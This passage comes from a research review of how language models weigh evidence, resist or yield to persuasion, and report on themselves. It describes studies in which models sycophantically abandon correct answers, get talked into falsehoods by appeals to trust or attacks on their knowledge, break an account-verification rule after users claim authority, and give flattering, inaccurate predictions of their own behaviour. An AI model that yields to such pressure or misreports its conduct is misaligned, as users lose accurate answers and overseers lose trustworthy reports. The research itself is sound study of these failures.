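True evidence raised both models' confidence on every set of questions. Conflicting evidence had no consistent effect. It lowered confidence slightly on the science questions, but on the mathematics problems it raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 74 to 93 per cent, while the model got only 2 per cent of the answers right.

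That result may not violate Bayes' rule, although it appears to, because the researchers recorded the model's confidence in whichever answer it gave. Suppose a model first answers 12 with 74 per cent confidence, then reads a worked solution ending in 15, and answers 15 with 93 per cent confidence. Its confidence in 12 has fallen sharply, as the rule requires, even though the recorded number has risen. The fault in that case would be that the model gives too much weight to worked solutions.

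The result in the last row of the table is harder to justify. An irrelevant passage lowered GPT-3.5's confidence and accuracy by 14 points each. Passages from a completely different field had a smaller effect, so the models had the most trouble with text that was nearly relevant. An irrelevant passage shouldn't make people get more questions wrong, though it might make them less confident. Being given a passage in an exam implies that it will help, so people may doubt an answer that it doesn't support.

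### The same credence with more or less behind it

These tests only check whether confidence moves in the right direction. How far it should move depends on how much evidence the model already has. If Ingrid had read twenty trials of zinc lozenges instead of two, her credence might still be 80 per cent, but one new trial would change it less.

Coins make this exact. Someone who starts with no idea how biased a coin is, and has seen k heads in n tosses, should give the next toss this probability of heads:

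p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

An observer who has seen one head in two coin tosses and another who has seen twenty in forty both put the chance of heads at 50 per cent. If the next toss is a head, the first should move to 60 per cent and the second only to 51.

*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this difference using the terms "content" and "weight". A belief's content is the prediction it gives now, and its weight is the number of new observations that prediction is worth. For a Bayesian observer, the weight is the number of tosses already seen.

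To measure weight, they gave models evidence about a coin, added sixteen new tosses and asked for an estimate. They repeated this with different shares of heads in the old and new tosses and fitted a line to the answers:

estimate = c + a × (share of heads in the old tosses) + S × (share of heads in the new tosses)

weight = 16 × a / S

For a Bayesian who has already seen 64 tosses, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so the weight is 64. A model that counts 16 new tosses together as much as the 64 old ones has a weight of only 16.

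The old evidence came either as a full record of the tosses in order or as a count of heads and tails. Both contain the same information about the coin's bias, so a model should give them equal weight. Li and colleagues picked out cases where a record and a count of 64 tosses had led a model to nearly the same estimate, then added the same sixteen tosses to each. In four of the six models in this test, the new tosses moved the estimate 1.6 to 2.2 times as far when they followed the count as when they followed the record. In Qwen3.8-27B they moved it 2.5 times as far when they followed the record, and in Qwen3-32B they moved it equally far in both cases.

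The full comparison covered nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. The models gave 64 tosses the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when shown a record, and of 9 to 151 when shown a summary. The table shows the weights for five of the larger models on two questions that should have the same answer, and every weight in it should be 64.

| | Heads expected in 100 tosses, record | Heads expected in 100 tosses, summary | Chance that the next toss is heads, record | Chance that the next toss is heads, summary |
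|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. The question also affected how Llama-3.1-8B weighed testimony from a source with a stated track record, who reported the coin's probability of heads. When asked about the next hundred tosses, the model kept to the reported figure whatever the new tosses showed. When asked about the next toss, it gave the report as much weight as 54 observations.

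Li and colleagues think the models make a new estimate from the text each time they answer, rather than keeping a running count of the evidence. In their view, the weight of a model's belief depends on what it recovers by rereading. When the researchers blocked Llama-3.1-8B's attention to the first 48 of 64 tosses, both the content and the weight of its belief fell to about a third, even though the model had processed the later tosses with the earlier ones in view.

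Editing activations gave a similar result. In two small models, an edit could make the model predict what it would have predicted from a different record. Sixteen new tosses removed most of the edit's effect, but a neutral passage about a library did not. In Qwen3.8-27B, the effect persisted. Researchers who edit a model's picture of Marcus should therefore check that the edit still works after his next few messages.

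Written reasoning mostly solved the problem. When three of the Qwen models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They then gave the 64 tosses as much weight as 58 to 67 tosses should have, whether they saw a summary or a record. They relied on the written total even when they had miscounted. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight close to 64 tosses, but GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the matching record.

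The evidence in most arguments isn't a count of heads and tails, so these figures may not carry over to beliefs about zinc. The problem still matters in practice because chatbots often replace a long conversation with a summary, and a model may then hold its conclusions much more or much less firmly than it did with the full conversation.

### How a claim is worded

A user's wording can also affect whether a model accepts a claim. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, built a benchmark called EoBench (short for "expression of belief") to find out which wordings persuade models. They replaced each of 3,462 facts with a falsehood, such as "London is the capital of France", and expressed each falsehood in 19 ways, which gave 65,778 items.

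A model then answered two separate questions, whether London is the capital of France and whether Paris is. It counted as persuaded only if it answered yes to London and no to Paris. The researchers left out any fact that the model got wrong without the misleading sentence. They tested 18 open-weight models with 1 to 30 billion parameters and dropped two that got too few of the facts right.

Six kinds of wording persuaded the models more than average: child-directed speech ("Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London"), imperatives ("Remember that..."), formal language, appeals to authority, suppositions and emotional appeals. Four others persuaded them less than average: counterfactuals, reports of someone else's belief ("My brother believes..."), weak claims ("might be") and questions ("Isn't London...?").

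Lower trust in weak claims, questions and belief reports is sensible. A speaker who says that London might be the capital of France has not vouched for it, and a brother's opinion is weak evidence unless he knows something about France. The grammar of a counterfactual implies that the claim is false, as in "London would be the capital of France if Berlin weren't the capital of Germany."

A user's appeal to authority deserves some extra trust, but less than the authority itself would, because the model has only the user's word for what the source says. If a user claims that the *World Factbook* gives London as the capital of France, and the model is already sure that the capital is Paris, the user has most likely misread or invented the reference.

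A claim isn't more credible because the speaker says "sweetie" or swears. One possible reason models treat it as more credible is that adults who talk this way in the training data are usually teaching children something true. That would make the habit understandable, but it would still be easy to exploit. Formal language is a slightly better reason to believe a claim, because encyclopaedias are more formal than gossip and more reliable.

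When a prompt uses an imperative or a supposition, it is hard to tell whether the model has changed its mind. If a user writes "Suppose London is the capital of France" and then asks whether it is, a model that answers "yes" may be going along with the supposition without having been persuaded. Similarly, a model could fail the belief confirmation task because it answered a different question from the one asked.

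Larger Llama and Gemma models accepted fewer of the false claims in EoBench. Instruction tuning usually had the same effect, although the tuned version of Qwen3-8B accepted more than its base model. Lower acceptance is only limited evidence of better judgment, because every claim in EoBench is false and a model that accepted nothing a user said would get a perfect score.

### Sycophancy and proper deference

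Many studies measure sycophancy, or agreeing with a view just because the user holds it, by counting how often a model changes its answer after the user disagrees. This count includes cases where the model should change its answer. If a chatbot tells Marcus that his lozenges contain no sugar, and Marcus replies that sugar is the first ingredient listed on the packet, the chatbot should correct itself. Even an opinion given without reasons can be evidence, because people's opinions are sometimes right.

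*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separates sycophancy from a model's response to opinions in general by asking the model for the same probability three times. The first prompt gives some evidence and no opinion. The second adds that an unnamed person expects a particular outcome, and the third attributes that expectation to the user ("I") instead. The difference between the first two answers shows how much the model moves in response to an unnamed person's opinion. Any further movement when the opinion is the user's counts as sycophancy.

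The researchers also prompt the model for its prior credence and for how likely the evidence would be if the outcome did or didn't occur. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate what the model's credence should be after seeing the evidence. This needs no correct answer, so it works for the tasks they chose: predicting how conversations end, judging whether actions are moral, and judging whether behaviour is acceptable in a given country.

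Sycophantic shifts appeared across models and tasks, but they did not always make the models' reasoning look worse. Suppose the evidence should raise a model's probability estimate from 60 to 75 per cent, but the model raises it only to 66. If the user's opinion then pushes the estimate to 75, sycophancy has hidden the original mistake. In models that already overreacted to evidence, the user's opinion usually increased the error.

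This method assumes that the user knows no more than the unnamed person. That is fair when both are judging a short story about a stranger, but not in a conversation about the user's own symptoms, where a model has good reason to give the user's word more weight.

### Accepting corrections and resisting manipulation

A model can avoid sycophancy by never changing its mind, so a good test needs cases where the user is right as well as cases where they are wrong. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, October 2026) includes both. It gave seven models questions in law, health, science and mathematics, and kept the questions that a model answered the same way every time. A simulated user then argued for a wrong answer where the model had been right, and for the right answer where it had been wrong.

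The user never gave a reason. Depending on the conversation, the user disagreed, claimed expertise, repeated the answer or named a textbook without saying what was in it. To do well, a model therefore had to re-evaluate the question independently.

The researchers scored the models with a measure from signal detection theory, a method for separating how well someone tells two situations apart from how readily they say yes:

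d′ = z(share of correct challenges accepted) − z(share of incorrect challenges accepted)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A model that accepts 80 per cent of correct challenges and 20 per cent of incorrect ones has a d′ of about 1.7. One that accepts 97 per cent of correct challenges and 88 per cent of incorrect ones has a d′ of only 0.7, although it corrects more of its mistakes.

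GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro did best, with a d′ of 1.5 to 1.8, and gave in to a wrong user at most 25 per cent of the time. Three Ministral models gave in to a wrong user 53 to 81 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so 55 to 97 per cent of the time. All four had a d′ below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave in to nearly every user, right or wrong. It abandoned a correct answer 4 per cent of the time when the user only asked it to double-check, so the pressure caused its concessions.

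The d′ scores depend partly on which questions are used. The questions a model gets wrong are probably harder, and it may defer to the user on them because it is less confident, without recognising that the user is right. Still, deferring more readily when less confident is a sensible standard.

When the user named a textbook, five of the seven models conceded more often, and four of them became worse at telling right users from wrong ones. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that could recognise the real ones would have become better at this. More forceful wording had little further effect, and the two GPT-6 models conceded less often in response to it.

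Instructing models to change an answer only for reasons that hold up when re-examined did not help much. When users claimed expertise, the instruction cut Llama's concessions to wrong users from 97 to 11 per cent, but it also cut its acceptance of correct challenges from 99 to 38 per cent. GPT-6 Luna changed its answers less often whether the user was right or wrong, and became no better at telling the two apart.

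In a second experiment, the models worked as customer-support agents and were allowed to change an account's email address only after the system had verified the user. Five of the seven never broke this rule, including Llama and DeepSeek, which had abandoned many correct answers. So a model that is easy to argue out of a fact won't necessarily be easy to talk into breaking a clear rule. Ministral 3B broke the rule in 58 of 672 conversations, 45 of them after the user had claimed authority. The models didn't need to judge the user's honesty, because the prompt stated the rule and the system reported plainly whether verification had succeeded.

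### Beliefs that should be hard to give up

Some beliefs should be hard to give up, even against a clever argument, because many other beliefs depend on them. Giving up the belief that the Earth is round, for example, would mean rethinking navigation, time zones and astronomy. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (first published in May 2026), Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla tried to argue models out of five such beliefs. They claimed that the Earth is flat, that the Apollo landing was fake, that evolution is false, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain and that 2 + 2 = 5.

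They tested eight models in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026, holding five fresh conversations with each model about each claim. Over up to twenty turns, the user appealed to friendship, argued that a model trained on data can't know anything, used the model's earlier concessions against it and criticised its style of arguing. None of this was evidence about the Earth or Spain. A model failed if it endorsed the falsehood or suspended judgement in any of the five conversations.

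Every model failed on at least one path. The October models typically gave way within three to eight turns, often after appeals to trust. Some of the February models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted those appeals but gave way when the user both questioned their knowledge and criticised how they argued.

The sceptical argument that a model's training data might be wrong is a poor reason to give up any particular belief. It may give the model reason to be slightly less sure of everything, but it doesn't favour a flat Earth over a round one, so its likelihood ratio under Bayes' rule is about 1 to 1. The models could have admitted that they had no answer to the argument and kept their belief anyway. According to Sokol and colleagues, none of them did so when they gave way.

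The results don't show how often models fail, since one failure in five counts the same as five in five. They also don't distinguish saying that the Earth is flat from suspending judgement, which is a much smaller lapse. Some of the prompts order the model to state the falsehood with no caveats, so a model that does so may just be following instructions. No humans were tested for comparison, and a person might well agree that the Earth is flat just to end such a conversation.

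A more basic difficulty is that all five claims in the study were chosen for their importance. A core belief is one that holds up better than others, so to find out whether models have any, one would need to put the same pressure on minor beliefs, such as the date of an obscure treaty, and see whether those give way sooner. Without that comparison, the study can show that the beliefs are not unshakeable, but not that the model holds them no more firmly than minor ones.

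### Drift over long contexts

A model's answers can also change when nobody is trying to trick it. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their position on a question, gave them a task, and asked again. In some experiments, two models debated a moral dilemma or a safety question for ten rounds. In others, a model read up to 80,000 words by or about a political or historical figure, then answered survey questions on subjects like gun control.

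The researchers also tested whether the models' actions changed, using tasks in which each option implied a position. The table shows the percentage of positions that changed.

| | Debate, stated position | Debate, actions | Reading, stated position | Reading, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
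| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 25.6 |

GPT-5 changed its stated position even more often, 72.7 per cent of the time, when the other model tried to persuade it with relevant information. Its stated positions tended to change in the first few rounds, while its actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer.

Changing one's mind after a debate can be reasonable. Moral dilemmas have good arguments on both sides, and some of GPT-5's changes on safety questions may have been sensible, since Claude often convinced its opponent that a request was harmful. A shift in a model's views caused by reading is more worrying if the text gave no good reason for it.

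Geng and colleagues tested whether a text had to discuss a survey question directly to change a model's answer. They deleted the sentences most relevant to each question before the model read the text. With the full conservative texts, Grok 4's positions shifted in 90 per cent of the selected cases. With up to 200 relevant sentences deleted, they still shifted in 83 to 90 per cent. A book's general slant seems to have been enough to change Grok's answers on subjects that the remaining text hardly discussed.

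That conclusion is tentative, because Grok also shifted in 77 to 90 per cent of cases when it read only the relevant sentences. Each figure is based on about thirty cases, and the method for finding relevant sentences selects those closest in meaning to the survey question, so it could miss a general argument about liberty that bears only indirectly on gun control. A reader who accepts a book's general philosophy might also reasonably apply it to new subjects. But an eighty-thousand-word book from one side contains a selected sample of the arguments, and a careful reader would allow for that.

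### Which updating rule fits

Bayes' rule describes these models well only when the evidence can be counted and the model writes out the counts before it answers. Grether's version of the rule, which has separate exponents for the weight of prior odds and the weight of new evidence, is a natural way to describe the other results. A model that resists changing its answer would have a high exponent on prior odds, while one that changes its answer too easily would have a high exponent on new evidence.

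In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city, then received another model's answer and that model's accuracy. The researchers sometimes left Gemma's first answer visible to it and sometimes replaced it with "xx".

Suppose Gemma is 75 per cent confident, so its odds are 3 to 1, and an adviser with 70 per cent accuracy disagrees. Bayes' rule gives:

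odds after disagreement = 3 × (0.3 / 0.7) = 1.29, a credence of 56 per cent

odds after agreement = 3 × (0.7 / 0.3) = 7, a credence of 87.5 per cent

Disagreement should therefore change Gemma's credence more than agreement does, but Gemma should still keep its answer. If it gave the disagreement an exponent of 2, its credence in that answer would fall to about 36 per cent and it would switch.

Kumaran and colleagues found that the models gave opposing advice far too much weight compared with supporting advice, so no single exponent for new evidence can fit both. The weight of the first answer also varied. Gemma changed its answer 32.5 per cent of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1 per cent when it was visible, although seeing it added no information about the city. Some of the changes in the hidden condition were random, because the model's answers vary from one run to the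 next.

No fixed rule fits all of these results. Li and colleagues' account, in which a model makes a fresh estimate from the text in its context, explains more of them than any formula. It would explain why a model is less likely to change an answer it can see than one that is hidden from it, why a book's slant affects answers on other subjects, and why a claim repeated in two tables outweighed a government source in Schuster and colleagues' experiments. It also correctly predicts that the layout and wording of evidence matter as well as its strength.

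The account doesn't explain why the GPT-6 models were so much better than Llama at telling right users from wrong ones. That ability presumably depends on how well a model can check an answer for itself. The account also comes from experiments with coins, so we don't yet know whether written reasoning would bring models as close to Bayes' rule on a question like Ingrid's, where someone has to judge how much weight to give a trial before combining it with other evidence.

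## Whether a language model can be said to hold an epistemology

Someone could accept every result about how models rely on sources and change their answers, and still deny that a language model has an epistemology. If a model has no beliefs, standards of belief have nothing to apply to.

### The sceptical argument

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Matjaž Perc make this case in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. Their argument, with a final step added to connect it to epistemologies, goes roughly like this:

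1. A language model produces text by repeatedly picking a likely next token, given the text so far.
2. Nothing in this process distinguishes true continuations from false ones, or registers how likely the model is to be wrong.
3. A system that can't do those things can't form, test or revise beliefs.
4. So a language model has no beliefs, even when its answers read like judgements.
5. An epistemology needs beliefs to govern, so a language model has no epistemology.

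The paper compares people and models at seven stages of judgement and finds a "fault line" at each. People start from perception and interpret whole situations, while models start from text and cut it into tokens. According to the paper, models also lack people's memories of experience, goals, causal reasoning, sense of their own uncertainty and stake in the outcome. Uncertainty matters most here because a person can decline to judge, but a model must always output something, and on this view "I'm not sure" is just another likely string of words.

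Quattrociocchi and colleagues worry that fluent answers make users feel they know something when nobody has evaluated the claim. Someone who gets a correct answer about zinc from a chatbot still hasn't judged the evidence for it.

The first premise is true, but it proves less than it seems to. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, gave the example of a model that correctly names Burundi as the country south of Rwanda. The model has predicted which words are likely to come next. It contains the information, but so does an encyclopedia, and an encyclopedia has no beliefs. Some readers took this to mean that a next-token predictor can never be part of a system with beliefs, a reading that Shanahan (2024) rejects in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*. He thinks the word "belief" applies most naturally to creatures that find things out, for instance by walking over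 to see whether a pot is full of water, and act differently as a result. A bare model is far from this, a chatbot is closer, and a system that can take in images, search the web or control a robot is closer still.

The second premise is too strong. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reviews work by researchers who trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using only a model's activations. One early probe failed on statements containing negations, so it was detecting something narrower than truth. Later probes did better, especially on large models. They may still be detecting a related property, such as being widely believed by experts, but the activations clearly contain information that correlates with truth.

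Cabitza and Colombo (2026) dispute the third premise in *Beyond Epistemia*, objecting that the sceptics compare a person who has instruments, archives and critics with a model on its own. People on their own often reason badly and are confident about the wrong things, and written records and adversarial review catch some of their mistakes. The objection to the comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that models have beliefs, and Cabitza and Colombo don't think they do. They would look for standards in the whole practice, including the prompt, the search tools and the user who checks the answer, rather than in the model alone.

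They also mention Nick Chater's theory that people have no store of hidden beliefs and improvise their judgements as they go. Models appear to make a fresh estimate from the text each time, but if Chater is right, this doesn't distinguish them from people as sharply as the sceptics' argument requires.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what a belief is. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes two common views. Representationalists look for internal states that represent the world, while dispositionalists look at behaviour. Some AI systems could have beliefs under either view, but the evidence needed to show it would differ.

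### Measuring a model's credences

Researchers often report a model's credence in something as they would any other property of the model. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) make three claims about this practice. Their semantic claim is that researchers generally mean these reports literally. Researchers want to train honest models, and a model could produce well-calibrated numbers by imitating a well-calibrated person, so they need to know the model's own confidence. Their metaphysical claim is that models may well have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive. Their epistemic claim is that even if models have credences, the usual techniques may not measure them.

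One technique is to ask the model for a number. The model picks its words partly at random, so the number is one of several it might have given. An experimenter can ask a hundred times and look at the spread of answers, but the spread depends on a setting called temperature, T:

P(token k) = exp(xₖ / T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ / T)

Here xₖ is the model's score for token k. Suppose "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, and "yes" has a probability of 75 per cent when T is 1. That probability rises to 90 per cent when T is 0.5 and falls to 63 per cent when T is 2, though the model's credence presumably hasn't changed. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and sampling from the full range of tokens. This avoids the distortion, but they still see no positive reason to think that the spread of answers reflects a credence.

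Another technique is to read the probability of "yes" directly. The trouble is that this probability belongs to a word, while a credence belongs to a claim, and a model can agree with a claim in many words. Keeling and Street consider adding up the synonyms:

credence = P("yes" words) / [P("yes" words) + P("no" words)]

Suppose a model is asked whether zinc lozenges shorten colds, and it assigns a probability of 42 per cent to "yes" words, 18 per cent to "no" words, 30 per cent to "probably" and the rest to irrelevant tokens. The formula gives a credence of 70 per cent (42 out of 60). It leaves out "probably", although that word also expresses an attitude to the claim, and there is no obvious way to combine its probability with that of "yes". The probabilities also change when the experimenter rewords the question.

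These problems affect most of the credences in the experiments on trust and updating, but they matter less for comparisons between credences measured with the same technique. Haiku's credences in the Harrow experiment may not measure anything exactly, but measurement noise is unlikely to explain why an endorsement moved its answers so much more for goat pens than for spirits.

### One number behind sixteen answers

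In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026), Smolin and Wilder tested whether it is useful to treat a model as having credences. They started from interpretationism, the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational.

Nine models received 500 cases in each of three subjects. They had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in a game of hidden roles was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For each case, a model answered 16 separate prompts. It estimated how likely something was in three of them and made a decision in the other 13, such as whether to test the patient.

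Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a model has one credence, z, for each case, and that its decisions depend on it like this:

log odds of deciding "yes" = a + b × log odds of z

The values of a and b can differ between prompts, but z must be the same for all of them. If the model's answers are inconsistent, no single z will predict them. For the most capable models, a z inferred from some of the answers correctly ordered the others in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Using two hidden numbers instead of one gave no detectable improvement.

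Some prompts described the same choice in different ways. A model might be told to say yes if the probability was above a third, told that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that would win two points or lose one. Weaker models often needed a higher credence to take the bet than to say yes in the other versions. In the strongest models this difference largely disappeared.

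For the best models, a single stated probability predicted the other answers over 90 per cent as well as all the remaining answers together did. This partly supplies the positive reason that Keeling and Street found missing. It also suggests that a capable model's expressions of uncertainty are more than words, since the stated probability also predicts the model's decisions.

A credence may be a property of the conversation as well as of the model. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

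The experiment covered only one-off questions with two possible answers, and Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all of it and still refuse to call z a belief. It also leaves a gap for anyone interested in epistemology, because a model's z for a patient shows how likely it takes kidney disease to be, but not whether it relied on the patient's age or blood pressure, or what would change its answer.

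### Belief and acceptance

Friedman and Duede argue that looking inside a model can't replace varied tests of its behaviour. They discuss Herrmann and Levinstein's proposal that an internal state counts as a belief if it is mostly accurate, fits with the model's other beliefs, works the same way across subjects and guides what the model does.

A state could pass all four tests without being a belief. Philosophers distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as settled for some purpose. A barrister may accept in court that her client is innocent while privately doubting it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay fairly constant across settings, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. A probe trained on one set of statements can't distinguish them. The same problem affects probes that read a user's attributes, since a model might accept an assumption about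 the user for one task only.

Researchers can separate belief from acceptance by keeping the evidence fixed and changing the practical situation, then doing the reverse. Friedman and Duede suggest varying the wording and purpose of the prompt, the tools available, the earlier conversation and the training. Some results look more like acceptance than belief, such as models agreeing that London is the capital of France when a user asks them to suppose it. Only their answers in other settings could show whether their beliefs had changed.

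### Five definitions of knowledge

Even if language models have beliefs, those beliefs may not count as knowledge. Fierro and colleagues adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models and asked 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, how much they agreed with each. In the table, "agreed" means the top two points on a five-point scale, and "disagreed" means the bottom two.

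| What it takes for a model to know a claim | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is true, and the model believes it and everything that follows from it, with no contradictions | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| The claim is true, and the model believes it and has a justification | 47% agreed | 57% agreed |
| The claim is in the model's store of knowledge, which needs no further analysis | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
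| The claim is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| The model believes the claim, and this leads to correct predictions about relevant matters | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

The fourth definition was partly a response to Gettier cases. It is the most popular with philosophers. It is also the hardest to test, because nobody has agreed on how to show that a model's answer came from aiming at the truth.

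Whether a model counts as knowing something can depend on the definition of knowledge. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B about platypuses. It answered that they are mammals and that they lay eggs, but also that mammals don't lay eggs. Because of this contradiction, the model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals under the first definition. It does under the second, because it gave a correct explanation when asked for one, and under the fifth, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is a useful rule for nearly every other mammal.

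The first definition seems too strict. Many people would say that mammals don't lay eggs and, if reminded of the platypus, would call it an exception. The second definition is easier to satisfy than it looks, because a model can write a good explanation that played no part in its original answer.

Among the philosophers, 54 per cent said that language models don't currently know anything and 11 per cent said that they do. Among the computer scientists, the figures were 31 and 34 per cent. But a model could have an epistemology without having knowledge. Someone who believes every rumour they hear has standards for accepting claims, but will gain very little knowledge by following them.

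### Asking the model

The easiest way to find out a model's standards would be to ask it. Psychologists have questionnaires on beliefs about knowledge, but no published study seems to have given one to language models and compared their answers with their judgements. One such questionnaire, which Sirnoorkar and Mamidpalliwar gave to physics students, scores each answer from 0 for the least sophisticated belief to 4 for the most. A model could probably score close to 4 on every question, regardless of how it treats a failed trial.

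Studies of other traits suggest that such answers would be a poor guide. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) had models predict their own behaviour on nine tests, including tests of sycophancy, bias and lying under pressure. On the sycophancy test, a model estimated how often it would abandon a correct answer after a user objected, for each of many exam subjects. Llama-3.3-70B wrongly predicted that it would never do so in any subject. The table shows how well various predictions matched the models' behaviour, averaged over the tests.

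| Source of the prediction | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself, with a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general, with the same description | 0.16 |
| The model, asked about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general, with the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, asked about themselves, with the exact test questions | 0.35 |
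| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models seem to have a rough theory of how AI assistants behave, but little knowledge of their own habits. When asked about themselves instead of AI in general, they mainly gave more flattering answers, and their estimates for harmful behaviour were 15 percentage points lower on average. Similarity between models can't fully explain this lack of self-knowledge. They found much the same exam subjects hard, but on tests of whether they followed a company's policies, most of the measurable variation was specific to each model.

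*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found an average correlation of only 0.09 between models' self-descriptions and people's ratings of their behaviour, although the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 or more. The correlation for guardedness was slightly negative, even though people could clearly tell which models were more cautious. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also compared 25 models and found that self-reports predicted behaviour poorly, even when the test scenarios closely matched the questionnaire.

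The most favourable evidence comes from *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026). Models' self-reports predicted their behaviour about as well as people's intentions predict theirs when the questionnaire was detailed and given in the same session as the behaviour test. In separate sessions, self-reports no longer predicted sycophancy but still predicted results on a calibration-based test of honesty. Self-report may therefore be more useful for some epistemic standards than for others.

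A model's description of itself can also match its behavior within one conversation simply because both follow the same instruction. In *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* (2025), models told to be open-minded scored as more open-minded on a personality questionnaire and changed their position more often after a counter-argument. The instruction was present both times, so this shows that models can follow an instruction consistently, which doesn't require them to know how they behave without it.

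A model's stated probabilities are informative even though its statements about itself are not. When a model puts a patient's chance of kidney disease at 30 per cent, that judgement about the patient is part of the behaviour an experimenter wants to study, whereas a statement that it values trials over anecdotes is a description of its own habits, which could be wrong.

### Developers' rules

Developers also publish rules for how their models should handle evidence. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should have calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with an official body's position. On contested political questions, it should give balanced information and, by default, keep its opinions to itself. It should also encourage users to think for themselves. Under the 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should express uncertainty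 where it matters and avoid sycophancy. On contested questions, they should take an objective point of view, without treating poorly supported claims as equal to well-supported ones, and help users make up their own minds.

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google, 2026) similarly proposes that AI systems should show that they are competent, make claims that others can test and behave with intellectual virtue. It is a research proposal and does not set rules for any model.

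A rulebook shows how a developer wants its models to behave, but training can fail to produce that behavior. OpenAI's rules reject sycophancy, yet its GPT-6 Luna models sometimes gave in to mistaken users in Basta and colleagues' experiment. A model's description of itself that matches the rulebook is weak evidence that the model follows the rules, because training on them may teach it to describe itself in their terms even if it doesn't follow them.

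### A pattern that predicts further judgements

Researchers can study a model's epistemology without deciding whether it has beliefs. In this modest sense, a model has an epistemology to the extent that its judgements about some evidence form a pattern that predicts its judgements about other evidence. Marchal and colleagues similarly define an epistemic AI agent by what it does, and leave open whether it can form justified beliefs.

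Suppose a model becomes much less confident that zinc lozenges work after a failed trial, but barely less confident after a friend's bad experience. If it is following a standard, it should also give trials more weight than anecdotes when it judges cough syrup. If the pattern holds only for zinc, the model may just be repeating something it has read about zinc. Quattrociocchi and colleagues could call the wider pattern a regularity in generated text, while an interpretationist could call it a standard of evidence. Both would make the same prediction about cough syrup, and that prediction could be wrong.

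To count as a model's own epistemology, the pattern must also predict that model's judgements better than other models' behaviour does. Otherwise many models share it, as seems to be the case with the ranking of sources in Schuster and colleagues' experiments. The weight models gave to past coin tosses is much less like a standard, because in several models it changed greatly with the form of the question.

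## How to design evaluations that would answer both questions

Two proposed experiments would come closer to answering both questions than any existing test. In one, a model reads real people's conversations and predicts how each person will react to new evidence. In the other, a model judges many versions of the same claim, and the experimenter works out which features of the source and the evidence change its answer. Researchers have tried most of the parts separately, but no published study seems to have combined them into either experiment.

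### Pairs of people who share a belief

For the first experiment, several hundred volunteers rate their credence in a list of claims, such as that magnesium tablets improve sleep, and say why they hold each view. They also fill in a questionnaire on beliefs about knowledge and have ordinary conversations with a chatbot. A week later they read new evidence about each claim and rate their credence again. The model gets only the conversations and has to predict the second ratings.

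The conversations should mention how sure the person is of each claim, because models are bad at guessing this. When Pohl and colleagues had six models guess people's starting views and then update them, every model's final views were systematically wrong. But the conversations should not include remarks like "I only trust trials". Holmov and colleagues found that an attribute is much easier to detect when a user states it than when they hint at it.

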